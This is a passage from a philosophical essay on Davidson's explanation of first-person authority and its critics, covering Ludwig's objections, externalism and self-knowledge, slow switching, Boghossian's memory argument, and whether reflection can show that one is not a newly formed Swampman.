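Davidson had offered an explanation of first-person authority three years earlier, in "First Person Authority" (1984). He thought that other philosophers had described the difference between speaking about one's own mind and speaking about someone else's without explaining it, and that this allowed a sceptical challenge. We need evidence to say what Jones believes, but Jones normally needs none. When people apply a word by two such different standards, we would normally suspect that it has two meanings. A sceptic can therefore ask why we should suppose that Jones ascribes to himself the same thing that we ascribe to him.

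The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson had answered that anyone who understands a word like "believes" must know that it applies in both ways. Davidson thought this correctly described how we use the word, but that the sceptic could accept it and still ask for a reason. Richard Rorty suggested that people once described themselves on the basis of their behaviour, then found they could do so without observing it, and began to defer to these new descriptions because they explained behaviour better. Davidson replied that a sceptic would take this as further evidence that the new descriptions were about something else.

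Davidson's own explanation begins with a speaker who says "Wagner died happy". Davidson grants that the speaker and a listener both know that the speaker holds this sentence true and knows what he means by it. Yet the speaker knows what he believes, and the listener may not, because you can know that a man understands his own words without understanding them yourself. Davidson must still explain why we should presume that speakers, but not their listeners, know what the speakers mean.

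Davidson explains first-person authority by arguing that a listener has to interpret the speaker, while the speaker cannot interpret himself in the same way. The listener depends on clues, such as what else the speaker says and does, where he grew up and whether he tends to joke. However easily she understands him, she may be wrong. The speaker has to think about some of these clues too if he wants her to understand him, but he "cannot wonder whether he generally means what he says". If he is asked when his sentence "Wagner died happy" is true, he can do no better than to say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. The listener can say this as well, but she has no guarantee that it is right, because he may be using "happy" in its old sense of lucky.

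Davidson imagines two people who have no language in common and nobody else to talk to. One speaks and the other tries to understand. The speaker can't be misusing a public language, because there isn't one. The best she can do is apply her sounds consistently to things she thinks the other can see. He can interpret her only if she does this, and her words will then generally mean what she intends them to mean. Davidson concludes that anyone interpreting a speaker has to presume that she usually knows what she means.

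In "Knowing One's Own Mind", he adds externalism to this explanation. A woman who has called water "water" all her life may be wrong about a particular glass, but she cannot have been applying the word to the wrong liquid all along, because the word got its meaning from the liquid she regularly applied it to. The external causes that seemed to threaten her authority therefore partly explain it.

In "The Myth of the Subjective", Davidson supposes that he cannot tell an echidna from a porcupine and calls every echidna he meets a porcupine. His word "porcupine" still means porcupine because of where he learned it. When he sees an echidna and says "That's a porcupine", he is wrong about the animal, but he still knows that he believes it is a porcupine. He doesn't need zoology to know this, because the same history gives the word its meaning whether he is describing the animal or his own belief.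 Leclerc rejects Davidson's account of token identity but calls this part of Davidson's work a breakthrough. Leclerc says that a second-order belief inherits its content from the belief it is about. Burge defended a similar idea.

If Davidson moved to Tasmania and regularly called echidnas porcupines for forty years, he would need to say whether, under the principle, his early lessons or his later habit determined the word's meaning. Either way, the word would mean the same in "That's a porcupine" as in "I believe that's a porcupine".

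### Ludwig's twin brother

Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, argues that Davidson has explained very little about first-person authority. He imagines a man whose twin brother grew up with him, went to the same schools and still spends most of his time with him, so that they know each other's ways of talking almost perfectly. If a speaker's authority came only from knowing better than others what his words mean, the brother should know the man's thoughts almost as well as the man does. But most of what the man thinks never shows in anything he says or does, so only he knows about it. Even when he speaks his mind, his brother has to judge whether he is sincere, which the man himself does not have to do.

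Davidson leaves this difference out of his argument by assuming from the start that speaker and listener both know that the speaker holds the sentence true. He admits that in real life the speaker is better placed to know this too, but relying on that advantage would mean explaining one unexplained advantage by another. Ludwig replies that the explanation does not work without it. If the brother could be at least as sure as the man about which sentences the man held true, then the man's better grasp of his own words would not guarantee him greater authority about his own beliefs.

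Ludwig adds that people could not learn what they believe by combining knowledge of which sentences they hold true with knowledge of what those sentences mean. Knowing that you hold a sentence true is already knowing something you believe. If you needed that knowledge before you could know any of your beliefs, you could never come to know any of them.

Davidson might answer that his argument is about why a listener ought to trust what a speaker says about herself, not about how the speaker works out her own beliefs. He agrees that people do not normally work them out at all. The argument is more convincing when read this way.

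In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, Winokur (2021) separates first-person authority from self-knowledge. On his account, authority is roughly the special deference that others owe to people who say what is currently on their minds. Self-knowledge is a further phenomenon, both privileged and peculiar. Davidson assumed that explaining authority in speech would provide "much, if not all" of the explanation of self-knowledge. But suppose a woman lies awake the night before her wedding, realises that she does not want to get married, and tells no one. There is nobody to interpret her and no statement to defer to, so the need to presume that speakers understand their words explains little about how she knows.

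Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, says that to overturn the presumption we must be able to explain how the speaker has been led astray. This fits Davidson's view of interpretation. An interpreter who decides that a woman is wrong about what she wants must explain why she made the mistake and make sense of everything else she says and does.

### Does interpretation explain authority or assume it?

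Ludwig also thinks that Davidson gets the explanation backwards, and that a speaker can be interpreted because she knows what she means. An interpreter must assume that she has this knowledge, but the need for that assumption does not explain why she has it. Similarly, anyone who tries to make a fist must assume that he has a hand, but this does not explain why he has one. To use her words consistently, a speaker must also know what she believes and intends, so Davidson's account of how she makes herself understood relies on the self-knowledge it is meant to explain.

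Davidson can reply that, in his view, to have a language is to be interpretable, so interpretability is not a further fact about a speaker. Ludwig finds this answer empty because, if speaking a language includes knowing what one's words mean, we cannot explain that knowledge by saying that the person speaks a language.

Ludwig has another objection, which he says he wishes he could state more clearly. A woman in a dreamless sleep still understands English and still holds many sentences true, in the sense that she would assent to them if she woke. Yet what she knows of her mind then differs enormously from what she knows of it when she is awake. Davidson's explanation never mentions consciousness, so it cannot account for the difference. Ludwig doubts that philosophers will find an illuminating explanation of how we know our own minds. He thinks that this knowledge is part of being a rational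 agent, and that we can use it to explain other things but cannot explain it by anything more basic.

Readers disagree partly about which of Davidson's remarks were meant to explain first-person authority. Many have thought it was the remark that "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. The speaker seems bound to be right, because he repeats his own sentence without the quotation marks. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* rejects this interpretation with an example. Someone who speaks no Spanish can say "I mean *está lloviendo* by 'está lloviendo'" and be right without knowing what she has said.

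The paper's other example is Mrs Malaprop, the character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson thought her words had that meaning on that occasion. She knows what she means, but if she tried to state it by merely repeating her words without the quotation marks, she would state it wrongly. So a speaker can repeat her own words in this way without knowing what she means, and a speaker who does know may do better to use other words.

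The same paper rejects the philosopher William Child's reading, on which Davidson thought externalism could explain first-person authority by itself. Two children who learn the word "table" from the same tables will mean the same by it, but each will still know what she means in a way that the other does not. According to the paper, Davidson's real explanation is transcendental: it starts from something we plainly do and argues to what must be true for us to do it. People understand one another, and they could not if speakers did not generally know what they meant. Davidson wrote in 1993 that his 1984 paper had perhaps not emphasised enough that his solution depended on his theory of meaning. This reading fits the example of the two people with no common language, but it leaves Davidson open to Ludwig's remark about the fist.

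Davidson's theory of meaning holds that an interpreter's evidence settles everything about what a speaker means. Lepore and Ludwig later claimed that this conflicts with first-person authority, because a speaker knows what she means without using that evidence. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, replies that the evidence that settles a question need not be the evidence a particular person relies on. A land registry may settle who owns a house, but the owner can know it is hers without consulting the registry. To establish a conflict, Lepore and Ludwig would have to show that a speaker could be right about her own meaning when an interpreter with all the evidence, and good reasons for his view, disagreed with her. Gross finds no argument from first-person authority to that conclusion. Davidson's theory of meaning could therefore be correct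 even if his explanation of authority fails.

### Knowing what we mean and knowing how we know it

In *On Knowing One's Own Language*, Smith accepts that Davidson has shown that we know what we mean, but says he has not shown how we know it. Smith notices that Davidson treats two similar questions differently. When asked how we know what we think without interpreting ourselves, Davidson answers that we know what we mean by the words that express our thoughts. When asked the same about what we mean, he answers that we could not be speakers if we didn't know it. That is a good answer to a sceptic who doubts that we have this knowledge, but Smith is asking what the knowledge consists in.

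Smith thinks it does not help that Davidson identifies mental states with states of the body. An interpreter can work out that a description such as "believes that Wagner died happy" applies to a man, but this gives the man himself no way of telling that it does. Smith compares him to someone trying to read a label on his own forehead without a mirror.

Smith thinks Davidson has left out what it is like to understand a language from the inside. When someone speaks a language we know, we hear what they are saying, whether we want to or not, without first hearing noises and working out what they mean. Davidson prefers to talk about meaning what we say rather than knowing what we mean, and he explains meaning what we say in terms of what an interpreter could make of our words. Smith says this leaves the speaker like Hamlet, whom a character in Goethe describes as having no purpose of his own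 in a play full of purpose.

Davidson could object that asking how a speaker knows what she means brings back the idea of inner observation. If she knew by consulting something in her mind, we could ask how she knew that she had understood it correctly, and so on without end. At some point she must simply understand. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a method by which speakers discover their own meanings, but Smith rejects inner observation too. He wants an account of the difference between a woman who says "está lloviendo" because she has noticed the rain and one who has learned to make the sounds from a phrasebook. Davidson can say that the first woman uses the words consistently, in the right circumstances, and intends others to understand her. That difference is real, but an observer could detect it, and Smith's complaint was that the woman herself does not have to observe it.

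### Mistakes about one's own mind

In *In Cold Blood*, Truman Capote describes two criminals, Dick Hickock and Perry Smith, planning a robbery. Dick keeps saying that there will be no witnesses. Perry is less sure, and remarks that "the ineffable happens". He seems to think "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". Dick complains elsewhere that Perry is always using "hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of".

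McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, uses this scene to argue that Davidson makes self-knowledge too easy. As McCullagh understands the account, a speaker knows what he is saying if he can state when it would be true by repeating his own words. Perry can do that, and so can nearly everyone, so we could never truly say that an ordinary speaker did not know what he was saying. Yet we do sometimes say it, and Dick seems to be right about Perry.

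Davidson would probably treat Perry as he treated Mrs Malaprop, and as he treated himself when he was confused about arthritis. Perry means "unexpected" by "ineffable" and knows that he does, but he doesn't know how other people use the word. McCullagh finds this unnatural, because Dick does not suggest that Perry is speaking a private language. But Dick's remark is a poor guide to what the word means when Perry uses it, because Dick is irritated and has no reason to care whether Perry misunderstands his own statement or only the word's dictionary meaning. The example is more of a problem for someone who accepts Davidson's explanation of authority and also thinks, as Burge does, that communal usage determines what Perry said.

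McCullagh's own solution is to distinguish several kinds of self-knowledge. Perry understands the word "ineffable" well enough to state that the ineffable happens, but not well enough for his statement to express a belief with the same content, since what he believes is that the unexpected happens. Most of us learn most of our words properly, so we usually believe what we sincerely state. We presume this about one another, and occasionally we are wrong. McCullagh agrees with Davidson that externalism does not threaten this presumption, because we already take people's surroundings into account when we say what they have stated and what they believe.

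Some failures of self-knowledge are more troubling than misused words. Suppose a man sincerely says that his new son-in-law is honest but counts the silver after every visit. He knows what "honest" means. Davidson allows for such cases because he thinks a belief is a disposition that shows itself in many ways over time, so what a man does can outweigh what he says. He also accepts that people lack authority about their unconscious attitudes, and observes that psychoanalysts often treat a patient's recovery of authority over an attitude as the only solid evidence that the patient had the attitude all along.

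But the Wagner argument explains only why the father-in-law knows what he means by "honest". It cannot explain why he is wrong about whether he believes his son-in-law is honest, or why he would usually be right about such a belief, because it begins by assuming that everyone knows which sentences the speaker holds true.

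## What swampman could know or feel about its own mind

The father-in-law is wrong about one of his beliefs, but he has many others. If Davidson is right, a new Swampman has no beliefs at all, although it will say that it believes in token identity and expects rain by evening. Being wrong about one's own beliefs requires having some belief about them, so Swampman would not be self-deceived, even though it sounds as if it is.

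### Beliefs about beliefs

In "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), Burge explains how a woman can know what she is thinking without knowing what gives her thought its content. Suppose she judges that she is thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet. She cannot make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever she makes it. When her twin on Twin Earth uses the same words, she thinks that twater is wet and judges that she is thinking that. Neither woman can mistakenly attribute the other's thought to herself, because whatever connects her thought with a particular liquid also connects her judgement about that thought with the same liquid.

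Much of what people know about their own minds does not fit this pattern. Boghossian (1989) points out in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that a man can judge that he believes or fears that writing requires concentration without believing or fearing it. A judgement about what he was thinking a moment ago does not make itself true either, and Boghossian regards knowing what one has just thought as a central case of self-knowledge.

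Davidson's remark about porcupines and echidnas applies to more cases but provides a weaker guarantee. It implies that he cannot be wrong about which species his belief is about, though he could still be wrong about whether he believes something or only hopes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* observe that Davidson's account seems to lack the self-reference in Burge's, so it may be unfair to read Davidson as claiming that such judgements are infallible.

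Both accounts give the same result for Swampman. In its first minute, it looks up and says "I believe it is raining". If the words "it is raining" mean nothing when Swampman utters them, adding "I believe" does not give them a meaning. Swampman has then made no claim about its own mind, and so no false one. An onlooker who reports that Swampman believes it is raining says something false, and so does one who reports that Swampman thinks it has this belief.

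Early in "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson asks whether we can "simply and straightforwardly think we have a belief we do not have". Swampman has no beliefs at all, including beliefs about itself, so it is not an example of this mistake. It lacks self-knowledge because it has no thoughts to know about.

Philosophers who think that Swampman has beliefs should say that it probably knows its present mind about as well as Davidson knew his. If it believes that there is cheese in the fridge, its belief about that belief inherits that content. Its mistakes would be about its past. For example, it would believe in token identity, but it would wrongly say that it had done so since before 1970.

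Burge's account is also a problem for Goldberg's suggestion that Swampman is an epistemic zombie, whose words might have meanings it cannot know. If Swampman's present dispositions are enough for it to think that water is wet, they should also be enough for it to judge correctly that it is thinking this. Goldberg would have to say that a judgement can guarantee its own truth without being knowledge.

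### To whom does it "seem"?

Davidson writes that Swampman cannot know his friends' names, "though of course it seems to". Swampman certainly seems to the friends to know their names, since it greets them by name. It is less clear whether Swampman could seem to itself to know them.

When it seems to a woman that she knows her neighbour's name, her state has content, because it is correct if she knows the name and incorrect if she does not. Stich could say that his replica was in such a state, because he credited it with beliefs. If Swampman has no thoughts, Davidson cannot say this about Swampman and must mean only that it acts like someone who knows the names.

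Could a creature with no thoughts still have an illusion of thinking? In "What Is Present to the Mind?", Davidson describes a view of the British philosopher Gareth Evans that seems to allow something similar. Evans, following Bertrand Russell, held that a person who uses a name that refers to nothing may suppose he is having a thought about a particular thing when there is no such thought to have. For example, a boy whose uncle has invented an explorer called Captain Hale may say to himself that Captain Hale was brave. The boy takes himself to be thinking about a certain man, but according to Evans he has no such thought.

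Even if Evans is right, the boy's illusion depends on thoughts that do have content. He believes that there was an explorer, that his uncle has told him about the man, and that he is now thinking about this explorer. So on Evans's view a thinker can be wrong about whether he is having a particular thought, but it does not follow that a creature could be wrong about whether it thinks at all.

Dreams may be a better example. A woman wakes up sure that she has proved an important theorem, then remembers the last line of the proof and finds that it is gibberish. While asleep, she may have had a feeling of understanding without understanding anything. Perhaps Swampman could have this feeling while it typed an article on radical interpretation. But the feeling itself, like a feeling of warmth, is neither true nor false. It would deceive Swampman only by leading it to believe that it had understood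 something, and a new Swampman cannot believe that. Whether Swampman could have even the feeling depends on whether it is conscious.

### Would Swampman feel pain?

Davidson could consistently say either that Swampman has sensations or that it has none. In "The Myth of the Subjective", he says that sensation plays a crucial part in causing our beliefs about the world, but he denies that it determines what those beliefs are about. So he could accept that a new Swampman sees the colours of the swamp and feels cold, and still claim that it has no thoughts.

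Fred Dretske denied that a being without a history could have experiences. He held a representational theory of experience, which philosophers find attractive partly because of cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness*. Bertie experiences something green, but nothing in front of him is green, and presumably nothing in his brain is either. Some philosophers concluded that he must be experiencing a nonphysical green thing. On the representational theory, his experience represents something green, and no green thing need exist, just as a story can be about a dragon.

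Dretske applied the theory to the whole mind. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* states Dretske's thesis in two parts: every mental fact is a fact about what something represents, and every fact about what something represents is a fact about informational functions. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske describes a radar screen with the kind of blip that an approaching aircraft normally produces. Even if no aircraft is there, the screen represents one as approaching from the east, because the equipment has the function of giving information about aircraft. If lightning assembled an identical screen from scrap metal, its blips would have no such function, so they would represent nothing.

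Dretske thought that evolution gives the senses the function of representing things. Swampman's eyes and nerves did not evolve, so on his theory they represent nothing. Swampman therefore has no experiences, and no feelings to notice. If it treads on a thorn, it will pull its foot away, swear and limp home, but it will feel no pain.

Pain seems unlikely to depend on the distant past. Boghossian, who thinks people can easily be wrong about their beliefs, suggests that sensations may be an exception. Being in pain seems to include being aware of it as pain, so it is hard to imagine someone overlooking her pain or mistaking it for something else. Joseph Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* similarly sets out the idea that the usual distinction between appearance and reality does not apply to conscious states.

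This does not refute Dretske, because he denies both that Swampman is in pain and that it seems to itself to be in pain. The stronger objection is that his conclusion is very hard to believe. Suppose Davidson had toothache when the lightning struck. Swampman has the same decayed tooth, inflamed nerve and brain activity, and it begs for a dentist. A dentist who accepted Dretske's theory would see no need for an anaesthetic to relieve pain.

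The representational theory also raises a difficulty about self-knowledge for people with ordinary histories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics argue that if the character of a colour experience depends partly on a person's surroundings, nobody could know she was having an experience of fire-engine red without first finding out what colour fire engines are. Burge and Davidson's reply about thoughts may help here. If a person's judgement about her experience gets its content from the same surroundings as the experience does, the two will match without any investigation.

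### Experience that depends on the present brain

The American philosopher Ned Block takes the opposite view. *Intentionality and Qualia* lists him among those who think that experiences have features that people can notice by introspection and that can vary independently of what the experiences represent. Block's best-known argument is about a planet called Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky there is yellow, but the inhabitants call it "blue". Scientists put colour-inverting lenses in a sleeping man's eyes and take him there, and when he wakes the sky looks the same as it always has. After many years of talking to the locals, he comes to mean yellow by "blue", and his beliefs about the sky change with the word. Block argues that the sky has looked the same to the man throughout.

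Dretske can reply that the man's visual system evolved on Earth, and moving to Inverted Earth does not change what it evolved to do. His experience still represents the sky as blue and is now wrong. This is a good defence of the representational theory against Inverted Earth, but it makes experience depend on having ancestors, which Swampman lacks.

If experience depends on the present state of the brain, as Block thinks, Swampman feels the toothache from its first moment. If Davidson is also right about thought, Swampman is in pain but cannot think that its tooth hurts or hope that the pain will stop. Swampman notices the pain in one sense, because the pain can hold its attention and make it groan. But it does not notice that it is in pain, because that would be a thought. So if pain has to register with whoever feels it, it must be able to do so without a judgement. Newborn babies give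 us an independent reason to think this, since they presumably feel pain long before they can judge that they are in pain.

Michael Tye agrees with Dretske that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, but he has given more than one account of how far representation depends on the past. On one version, an experience represents whatever would cause it if the creature's senses were working in the best conditions. For an evolved animal, these are the conditions its senses are adapted to. Swampman has no adaptations, but Tye can appeal to conditions in which its responses would help it to flourish. Its eyes would then represent colours from the start, so it would have colour experiences despite having no history. This avoids the dentist problem but gives up Dretske's simple explanation of why blips and experiences represent anything.

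Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, think that experience itself brings some content with it. When Swampman opens its eyes, it has an experience as of something tall and brown a few yards away, and they would say this experience is already accurate or inaccurate, whatever caused similar experiences in the past. Some supporters extend this view to conscious thought, because hearing a sentence with understanding feels different from hearing it as noise. If they are right, anything that has an experience exactly like that of thinking that it is raining has a thought with at least part of that content. Swampman would then have thoughts as well as the feeling of thinking, and it could notice what it was thinking.

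Experience probably could not supply all the content that Swampman appears to have. Boghossian recalls an old theory on which thinking consists in having images, and an image's intrinsic features alone determine what it represents. He says that nobody now finds either claim plausible. A mental picture of Davidson's house would fit any house that looked the same, so the picture alone cannot determine which house a thought is about. Experience seems able to provide at most general content, such as that there is a white building with a porch. But even general content would refute Davidson's claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all.

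### Slow switching

Burge's 1988 paper also describes a case in which someone's thoughts change without the person noticing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a government agent secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. When he wakes up, he drinks from the tap and calls the liquid "water". At first his word still means water, so he is wrong about what is in the glass. After he has spent years drinking twater and discussing it with people who have never encountered anything else, his word comes to mean twater. Philosophers call this slow switching. According to Boghossian, most externalists accept that concepts would change this way, and Burge and Davidson both say so explicitly.

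Oscar would notice no change. Before the move he could correctly judge that he was thinking that water is a liquid, and years later he could correctly judge that he was thinking that twater is a liquid. Burge says that Oscar is right both times and just as justified as ever. He only lacks the ability to compare the two thoughts and say when one replaced the other.

Boghossian doubts that such judgements amount to knowledge. A woman can normally know that the coin in her hand is a dime without ruling out forgery, but not if there are many forged dimes in her neighbourhood, even if she is unaware of them. Similarly, most of us can ignore Twin Earth, but someone who travels between the planets must be able to rule out that he is thinking about the other planet's liquid. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, points out that Boghossian supposes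 that Twin Earth exists and that the traveller really goes there, whereas Burge had treated the switch as a mere logical possibility.

Looking inward would not help the traveller. Boghossian imagines a currency in which all coins look the same, but those from one mint are worth five cents and those from another are worth ten. Nobody could tell what a coin was worth by inspecting it, because its value would depend on where it was made. He argues that if externalism is true, nobody could tell what a thought was about by inspecting it either. Davidson would agree, since he denies that we know our thoughts by inspecting anything.

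### The memory argument

Boghossian then argues that Burge's self-verifying judgements are not knowledge even at the moment when someone makes them. His argument turns on what Oscar can know later about his earlier thoughts:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew before the move.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not now know what he was thinking before the move.
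4. So he did not know it at the time.

Boghossian regards the first step as a platitude about memory and stipulates the second. He supports the third by saying that Oscar could find out what he used to think only by discovering which planet he was on at the time and how long he had been there. Boghossian presents the argument as part of a paradox, not as a reason to accept that people do not know their own minds, and he hopes that studying it will show what self-knowledge requires.

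Critics have rejected each of the three premises. Anthony Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who has seen a barn may know that there is one nearby, but she may lose that knowledge if she then enters a district full of fake barn fronts, even though her memory is perfect. Moving to Twin Earth could undermine Oscar's knowledge in the same way. If so, Oscar might know his thought on Monday and not know it years later, which is all Burge needs.

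Peter Ludlow also attacked the first premise, arguing that the content of a memory depends on where the person is when he recalls it. After enough time on Twin Earth, Oscar's memories of thinking about water become memories of thinking about twater, so he has lost knowledge although his brain has stored everything normally. Oddly, this means that true memories become false. If Oscar loved water as a child, he will later say "I loved water as a child" and mean that he loved twater, which he had never tasted. Ludlow answered that memory should give us information in terms that suit our present surroundings. If Oscar once learned that people can drown in water, it is useful for him to remember that they can drown in twater. But this defence works better for facts about drowning than for facts about what Oscar once thought. Brueckner objected that if Oscar can no longer recall anything about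 water, he has forgotten something, and the second premise is false.

Burge rejected the third premise. He thinks that memory, when it works properly, preserves the content of earlier thoughts, so Oscar on Twin Earth can still remember thinking that water is a liquid. He cannot tell this thought from its twater counterpart, but he could not on Earth either. Burge's reply is the most natural of these, because people usually expect memory to preserve what they thought. But it requires Oscar to keep his old concept of water when he acquires the new one. Boghossian mentions this possibility and calls it more interesting, but for simplicity he assumes that each new concept replaces the old one. If the old concept is completely gone, it is hard to see how Oscar could remember a thought that contained it.

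Richardson complains in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that both the memory argument and its critics overlook scientific research on memory. Much of that research suggests that people partly reconstruct past events when they recall them, which fits Ludlow's view better than Burge's. But finding out how often people remember their thoughts accurately would not settle what those thoughts are about.

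The argument is also limited in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if switched travellers do not know their own thoughts, it does not follow that people who stay at home do not know theirs. Gallegos thinks that earlier replies block Boghossian's reasoning but do not explain when self-knowledge is possible, as he had hoped they would.

### What Swampman would remember of its first days

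Swampman undergoes a change like Oscar's, except that Oscar goes from one thought to another and Swampman starts with none. Suppose that after a year Swampman thinks, by Davidson's standards. It remembers sitting in the kitchen on its first evening and thinking that the house was cold, but according to Davidson it had no such thought.

The memory argument does not apply here, because on the first evening Swampman knew nothing that it could later lose. The dispute about memory still matters, though. On Ludlow's view, Swampman's recollection gets its content from its present circumstances, so it now believes that it once thought the house was cold. On Burge's view, memory can preserve only a thought that occurred, so the recollection must have got its content in some other way. On both views the belief is false, and it is a kind of mistake about its own mind that Swampman could not make that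 first evening.

Swampman could not have observed the change as it happened. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find it empty. Davidson says the man must be aware that his belief was false in order to be surprised. If Davidson is right that all belief requires this kind of awareness, Swampman could not have acquired beliefs about houses before it could think about those beliefs.

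While Swampman's word "house" is still acquiring a meaning, the meaning of its sentence "By 'house' I mean house" is equally unsettled. Swampman could not use its thoughts about its thoughts to check whether they had content yet, because both would be acquiring content together, and it would already have to be thinking in order to ask.

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a man, Smith, who learns that someone has been switching him between the two planets, but not when. His judgements about his current thoughts are still self-verifying, but he cannot tell which liquid he was thinking about last year. Other people could tell Swampman the exact date of the lightning, and it could still be unable to say which of the thoughts it remembers was the first it really had. Historians with a complete record of its life might also be unable to tell, since Davidson does not think there need be a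 precise moment when thought begins.

Swampman's memory of the cold kitchen might be partly true. If experience depends only on the present brain, Swampman did feel cold that evening, and its only mistake is to think that it also had a thought about the cold. If Dretske is right, it did not feel cold either.

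## Whether reflection can show that I am not a new swampman

After a year, Swampman could not tell from its memories that it had begun in a swamp, because it would seem to remember Davidson's childhood. Other people cannot rule out a similar origin from their memories either. If lightning had formed a woman a moment ago as a copy of someone who had toast for breakfast, her brain would hold the same traces of the toast. Dretske, in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, recalls that Bertrand Russell raised this doubt about the whole world, asking how we know that it did not begin a few moments ago with its fossils, history books and memory traces already in place.

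If Davidson is right about Swampman, there seems to be a quick answer, at least for one's own case:

1. I am thinking.
2. A new swampman does not think.
3. So I am not a new swampman, and I have a past.

A woman can apparently know by reflection that she is thinking. Davidson's argument that a new swampman has no thoughts is philosophical, so she can follow it by reflection too. Together these premises entail that she is not a new swampman, so she seems to have learned something about her own history without consulting any record or witness.

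This argument looks too easy, and it looks worse with some other theories of content. On Davidson's theory, the woman can conclude that she has dealt with things in the world and with at least one other speaker, and so that she is not the only person who has ever existed. Millikan thinks that beliefs require ancestors shaped by natural selection, so if she is right, the same reasoning would establish evolution without the kind of evidence Darwin needed. On Lalor's theory, a moment's feedback may be enough for thoughts to have content, so the woman would learn only that she has existed for a few seconds.

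### McKinsey and Boghossian

The argument belongs to a family that philosophers have discussed since 1991, when Michael McKinsey published "Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out three claims that McKinsey thought externalists could not consistently accept together:

- Oscar can know, without empirical investigation, that he is thinking that water is wet.
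- That he is thinking this conceptually implies E, where E is some fact about his relations to outside things or to other speakers.
- Nobody can know E without empirical investigation.

McKinsey uses "conceptually implies" to mean that Oscar could deduce E from the fact that he is having the thought, using only self-evident rules and truths he can know from the armchair. If so, he could also know E from the armchair, which McKinsey thinks is absurd.

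*What the Externalist Can Know a Priori* (Boghossian 1997) gives a more specific version. Oscar reasons that if he has the concept of water, then water exists, and that he does have the concept, so water exists. An externalist might reply that people can have concepts of things that do not exist. Boghossian therefore imagines Dry Earth, where the lakes and taps are dry but everyone shares a mirage of a clear, tasteless liquid, and asks what concept the inhabitants express by "water".

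The concept that "water" expresses on Dry Earth might be compound, such as that of a clear, tasteless liquid that flows in rivers. But an externalist who relies on Twin Earth has to treat our own concept of water as simple, and Boghossian does not see how the presence of water could affect whether a concept has parts. If the Dry Earth concept is simple, though, nothing determines what it would apply to, because no liquid is causally connected to it. Boghossian concludes that the externalist has to say that the word expresses no concept there. From his armchair, Oscar can follow this argument and know that his own word expresses a concept, so he can deduce that water must have existed at some time. Boghossian takes this to show that externalism and armchair self-knowledge cannot both be true, and leaves open which to reject.

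### Any past at all

The usual objection to these arguments is that thinking about water does not require water. Burge pointed out that a chemist in a waterless world might theorise that hydrogen and oxygen combine, and so come to think about water. Anthony Brueckner inferred that Oscar could deduce at most that either water exists, or he has such a theory, or someone in his community does. McKinsey (2002), in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, replied that he had used the letter E so that it could stand for any such fact, however complicated, since Oscar could not know any of them just by thinking.

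The objection has no direct bearing on the swampman argument, which is not about water. Burge's chemist has encountered hydrogen and oxygen, or at least other things in terms of which she can describe them, whereas a new swampman has encountered nothing. It may be surrounded by water, but on Davidson's view the water gives it no thoughts, because the swampman has not interacted with it. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye objected to Boghossian that people cannot tell by reflection alone whether a concept is simple. That may be true, but Davidson's verdict applies to both simple and compound concepts.

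The premise that I am thinking is also safer than Oscar's premise about water. Someone secretly switched between Earth and Twin Earth may not know which liquid he is thinking about, but he can still know that he is thinking. Nobody can judge falsely that she is thinking, since judging is a kind of thinking. A new swampman might say "I am thinking", but on Davidson's view it would not be making that judgement.

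The swampman argument is harder to answer than McKinsey's. In his 2002 paper, McKinsey gives up the principle that people can always know by reflection alone what they are thinking. He imagines a new student, Dave, who sees Larry, the head of the department, sweeping the seminar room in old clothes and takes him for a janitor. Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor, but he cannot know by reflection alone that he thinks this, because he could then also know by reflection alone that Larry exists. Dave's lack of this self-knowledge is not very disturbing. But if having any thought at all conceptually implies having a past, McKinsey's solution would mean that Dave cannot know by reflection alone even that he is thinking.

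### Chappell's reversal

The philosopher Richard Chappell reverses the argument in a blog post, *External Conditions on Meaningfulness* (2011). Chappell starts from the claim that I know by introspection that I have meaningful thoughts. If I also knew that meaningful thought required some external condition, such as a suitable history, I could infer that the condition held. But I cannot find that out by introspection, even combined with philosophical reflection on what thought requires. Chappell concludes that thought has no such requirements, and that an isolated Swampman would have meaningful thoughts just as its original does.

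The same argument can therefore be used to prove that I have a past or to refute Davidson. Both sides accept that I know that I think, and that if I knew by reflection alone that thought required a past, I could know in the same way that I had one. A follower of Davidson is more certain that thought requires a past than that reflection is too limited to show I have one, while Chappell is more certain of the limits of reflection.

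Chappell's conclusion doesn't quite follow from the post's claims about knowledge. Suppose that thought requires a past, but that nobody could discover this without empirical research. Then I could know by reflection that I think but not that I have a past, even though Davidson's claim about Swampman would be true. To reject Davidson's claim, Chappell has to add that if it were true, philosophers could know it without empirical research.

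A commenter on the post made this objection. Chappell answered that fundamental philosophical truths could not have been otherwise and that, if we know them at all, we know them without empirical investigation. The commenter replied that some necessary truths, such as that water is H2O, are empirical discoveries, and that perhaps we have to observe how people use language before we can see that thought depends on it. Chappell thinks "meaningful thought" is less like "water" than like "watery stuff", a term that applies to anything with the right evident features, whatever its underlying nature. But someone who thinks a brain state's history helps make it a thought has no reason to grant that its evident features settle whether it is one.

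### Can anyone know Davidson's premise from the armchair?

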